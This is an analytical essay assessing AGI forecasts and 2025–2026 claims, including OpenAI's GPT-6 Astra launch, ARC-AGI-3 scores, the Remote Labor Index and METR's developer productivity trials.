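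Roose answered in the column itself that people would argue about whether a system was "real" AGI, but that these arguments mostly wouldn't matter. For many decisions he is right. A teacher who sets essays for homework, for example, has a problem whether or not the system counts as AGI. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) concluded that OpenAI's latest model was not proven to be AGI, but that a system could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition.

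But if it doesn't much matter what counts as AGI, then it doesn't much matter when AGI arrives, and Roose's dates are less informative than they seem. An official planning for unemployment needs to know which jobs AI will be able to do, and a forecast of "AGI in 2026" doesn't include that information.

Read also objected to picturing AGI as a threshold, "like Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch". He thought this left people waiting anxiously for a single event instead of paying attention to how AI was already changing businesses and politics. This is a stronger objection to the slogan than to Roose's advice, since people can prepare for gradual change too.

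His last objection was that journalists who say AGI is coming help AI companies raise money. He asked them not to say "Are you feeling the AGI?" because "You become part of the industry when you do that." He also worried about employers, who were hearing that AI would let them cut labour costs. Whether they replaced their staff would depend on decisions that journalists could still influence. If so, forecasting mass automation could help cause some of it.

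Read had a more specific worry about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which let OpenAI leave the partnership once its board declared AGI. Siegler (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that by September 2026 AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

None of this shows that Roose was wrong, because a forecast can be true even if someone profits from it. Read advised dropping the term and describing AI as something like the next printing press or the next internet. That may describe the models of 2025 well, but it doesn't help a journalist who expects machines to do most office work and wants to warn people about it.

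### Heaven's comparison with conspiracy theories

Will Douglas Heaven was harsher in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2025. He thought belief in AGI shared three features with a conspiracy theory: it was flexible enough to survive failed predictions, promised a better future to people who uncovered a hidden truth, and offered salvation from the horrors of the world. He admitted the comparison was imperfect and said he didn't mean to dismiss the field's "often jaw-dropping results".

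Heaven's main example of flexibility was the response to GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025. Believers moved back their predicted dates for AGI but kept their belief. He also talked to Jeremy Cohen, a scholar who had studied an Arizona community whose members thought they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong. Cohen saw parallels with AGI.

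The comparison does capture how believers talk to outsiders. Heaven wrote that researchers who took AGI for granted seemed to "know something I don't", but that nobody had ever been able to tell him what. It also captures how convenient the belief can be. One senior executive at an AI company said AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were any further the company couldn't recruit from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were any closer there would be no point.

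The comparison to a conspiracy theory fits less well in other respects. Conspiracy theorists explain events by a secret plot, whereas AI companies announce what they are trying to build and ask investors to pay for it. Heaven suggests that the people secretly in control may be the ones promoting AGI. Those people are selling something, which is a good reason to be suspicious of them, but they are doing it openly.

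The larger problem is that people can check AI forecasts. The immortalists explained away each death to keep their belief unchanged. Someone who sees a weak model and moves their date from 2027 to 2030 has changed their belief in the direction of the evidence. Such revisions would look like excuses if the dates only ever moved later and nobody became less confident. But Patel moved his date closer in 2026 and explained why, while Erdil has seen the same year of progress and still predicts 2040.

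Heaven's comparison works best against people who say only that AGI will come eventually, because no disappointment could count against that claim. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expected AGI in about five years, told Heaven that the real article of faith was the belief that it won't happen. Heaven asked what would happen if AI didn't keep improving. That was a fair question after GPT-5, but a year later AI had improved a great deal, at least in mathematics.

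### Scoring the column

Roose predicted that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly in 2025. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company wasn't officially calling the model AGI, but Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI.

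Roose's prediction has already come true if read generously, but a strict reading requires a formal announcement, which could still come by his deadline at the end of 2027. His timing was good on either reading.

However, Roose was forecasting what a company would say. Companies choose when to make such claims and can profit from them, so the forecast could have come true with barely any improvement in the models, or failed despite great improvement because companies avoided the word on legal advice. Some readers mistook it for a forecast of AGI itself. Zitron summarised Roose as saying that AGI would be here within two years, and AGIRecord lists 2026 as his "predicted arrival".

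Roose is partly responsible for this. When he wrote that people should prepare even if AGI came "a decade later than I expect", in 2036 rather than 2026, he gave a date for AGI itself. That second forecast is harder to score because it depends on how AGI is defined. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI had arrived before Roose wrote his column. If AGI has to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, 2026 looks too early. Even Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, says today's models still can't learn well enough to take over white-collar work.

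## The phrase in product launches, 2025 and 2026

On 17 February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that trying GPT-4.5 had been "much more of a 'feel the AGI' moment" for "high-taste testers" than he had expected. The technology site BGR contrasted this with his post from four weeks earlier, in which he complained about hype, said OpenAI had not built AGI and told people to "cut your expectations 100x!"

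OpenAI released the model ten days later. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the model's capabilities already lagged behind competitors'. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz liked its taste and writing but recommended other models for code or problems that need long reasoning. The testers may well have been right about what they noticed, but it wasn't what most people needed from a new model.

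The phrase appeared again on 17 July with the launch of ChatGPT agent, which used its own computer to carry out requests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives examples that include planning a Japanese breakfast and buying the ingredients. Altman wrote that watching the agent do complex tasks on a computer had been a real "feel the AGI" moment for him.

A moment like this is evidence that the product beat the person's expectations. Someone who expected an agent to finish a tenth of its tasks would be astonished to see it finish half, while someone who expected nine tenths would be disappointed. If people had cut their expectations a hundredfold, as Altman asked in January, more of them would have felt the AGI in February.

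The feeling is a poor guide to reliability. If an agent succeeds at 30% of tasks, someone who tries five has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success, and may remember it for weeks, but the agent will complete all five in only about one of every 400 sets of five. One impressive task also doesn't show how many other kinds of task the agent can do, or whether anyone would pay for the results. That October, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT agent on real freelance projects, and it did acceptable work on 1.3% of them. Those projects were much harder than the errands OpenAI advertised, such as buying breakfast, so the agent could still have been useful for those errands.

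### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with "computer use" as the main feature. The training run was OpenAI's largest and used more than 100,000 chips in Texas. In a demonstration video that Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, called another demonstration seamless, "albeit staged".

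OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report Siegler quotes. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said OpenAI's founders had expected a single point that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all." He thought most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one.

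This is a sensible way to talk about gradual progress, but it leaves very little to test. To refute Brockman, a critic would have to show that nobody could reasonably feel that the AGI era had begun. *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) also quotes him telling reporters that he would "leave it up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's charter had defined AGI by the work a system could do, but its president was now letting each user decide.

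OpenAI didn't declare AGI on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the results there make it hard to say why the era should begin with this model. Astra scored 64.6% on a set of scientific research tasks, against 22.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, both behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

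Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and said another 400,000 Nvidia chips were coming online next. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's Texas campus, who had called the site's home town "the birthplace of AGI".

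On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The two posts are compatible, though The Next Web contrasts them. Jan Leike had asked his colleagues to combine much the same attitudes in 2024.

### The charge of marketing

Siegler thought AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was treating it as one, and was disappointed that OpenAI would be so flippant. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) also called AGI a marketing term and compared the demand for belief in it to a church's catechism. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded like he was "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips."

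He had chips to sell. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and held $99 billion in shares of its own customers. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* gives this as the commercial background to Brockman's phrase. These interests make the two men's word weaker evidence for the claim, though they don't make the claim false.

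Huang's record weakens it further. He had already declared AGI twice, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He didn't mention that test in September, and nobody had shown that Astra could pass it. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) made the same complaint about Brockman.

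Investors, who also had money at stake, reacted less dramatically. When markets reopened, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, although shares in some companies that depend heavily on OpenAI rose. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices were a poor guide because they reflect so many other things. He prefers inflation-adjusted interest rates, known as real rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates.

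If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10%, real rates should be near 10%. They had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but were still far below that level. Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cited a paper by two MIT economists, which found that long-term Treasury yields had fallen by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. He said this would suggest that investors had been disappointed.

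But a fall in yields, like a tester's astonishment, depends on what people expected. A very good model could disappoint investors who had hoped for a better one. The level of rates is more informative because it suggests that investors as a group were not planning for explosive economic growth, though they might be wrong.

### Games without instructions

Supporters of the AGI claim had better evidence in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach that goal. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how few actions a player needs, so trying every move earns little credit. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

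According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions. The adapter mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

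Before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for preserving the reasoning. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said they were puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI has a point, since customers can use these settings too. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to test every company's model under the same conditions, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

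Both scores are useful, but many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done so. A fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The publicity exaggerated the improvement, but it was still eightfold.

With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay human participants for more than a thousand attempts at ARC Prize's rates.

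ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which a lot of paid work lacks. For example, a client may not know what they want until they see a draft they dislike.

### Paid work and the charter

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is that AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files, and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

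The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a bathroom redesign to show why evaluators have to look closely. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture should have shown was malformed. When the center tried using an AI judge instead of people, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that human evaluators had passed.

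Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Astra scored 20.8% on the index. This means it matched the professional on about one project in five, while the charter's definition requires AI to outperform humans on more than half. The index also favours AI by leaving out physical jobs. Its projects lean towards design and media, so AI might do better on ordinary office work, but Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Brockman's announcement was therefore premature by the charter's definition.

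OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on economically valuable work, and the company had its own test of such work, called GDPval. Oddly, the results tables on its launch page for Astra don't include GDPval.

Scores on the index have also risen very quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the results the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, doubling roughly every three months. Some of the gain came from better tools around the models, such as a second agent the center added for the July tests to criticise the first one's work before delivery. Clients can use such tools too, so the improvement still counts.

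A design studio planning its hiring would need to know both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. In October 2025, the studio could have correctly concluded from the 2.5% figure that AI couldn't do its work, but if it had hired for 2026 as if that would remain true, it would have had good reason to regret this by November 2026. A studio that looked only at the speed of improvement might have replaced its designers with Astra in September, and then had to reject or repair about four projects in five.

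It is harder to predict which jobs AI will be able to do next. AI usually does worse at coding tasks that take people longer, but the center found no such decline across the freelance projects. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music. AI may not master the remaining projects in order of how long they take people. The rate also can't double many more times before it reaches 100%.

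### Developers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge a tool even after using it for hours on work they know well. In the first half of 2025, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks from their own projects to be done with or without AI. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

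METR tested early-2025 tools, and its margin of error ran from tasks taking 2% longer to 39% longer. Even at 2%, the programmers would have been wrong to think they had saved time. METR didn't establish why they misjudged it, but waiting for an AI to write code may feel easier than writing it, and people could easily mistake less effort for less time.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones had worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both margins of error included the possibility that AI had no effect, but METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than estimated.

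METR thought so because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that would have shown the biggest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

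Programmers who turn down paid work to keep using a tool provide stronger evidence than a post on X, because they give up income. But the participants in the first trial would probably have defended their tools too. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. In retrospect, they put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial was finding a slowdown that spring. Both results could be right, because the two groups were different and value is not the same as speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

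### Sceptics who fell behind

Impressions can also lag behind progress. Before ARC Prize launched its games, its researchers expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. Testing Astra showed them they were wrong, and they now say that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. They could see their mistake immediately because they had already measured human players.

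Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also had to revise his opinion of coding agents within months. In October 2025 he said they were overhyped. In late January 2026 he wrote that they had crossed a threshold of coherence around December, and that this had changed programming. He may have been right both times, but his October opinion was out of date by February.

Halperin's test of AI had a similar problem. To explain why he thought AGI had not arrived, he told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours." OpenAI had only just begun releasing Astra, which it promoted mainly as better at operating a computer. Halperin's experience was good evidence about the AI most people were using that week, but not about Astra, the model Huang was praising.

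Marcus had avoided this difficulty by writing a test in advance. With Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, he proposed ten tasks and said that an AI completing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The list gives his critics something definite to argue with, which Huang's post did not. But one of the tasks is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Marcus had also helped develop a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, and very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. An AI could equal most office workers and still fail several of his tasks, so someone who waited for it to pass before making plans could wait too long.
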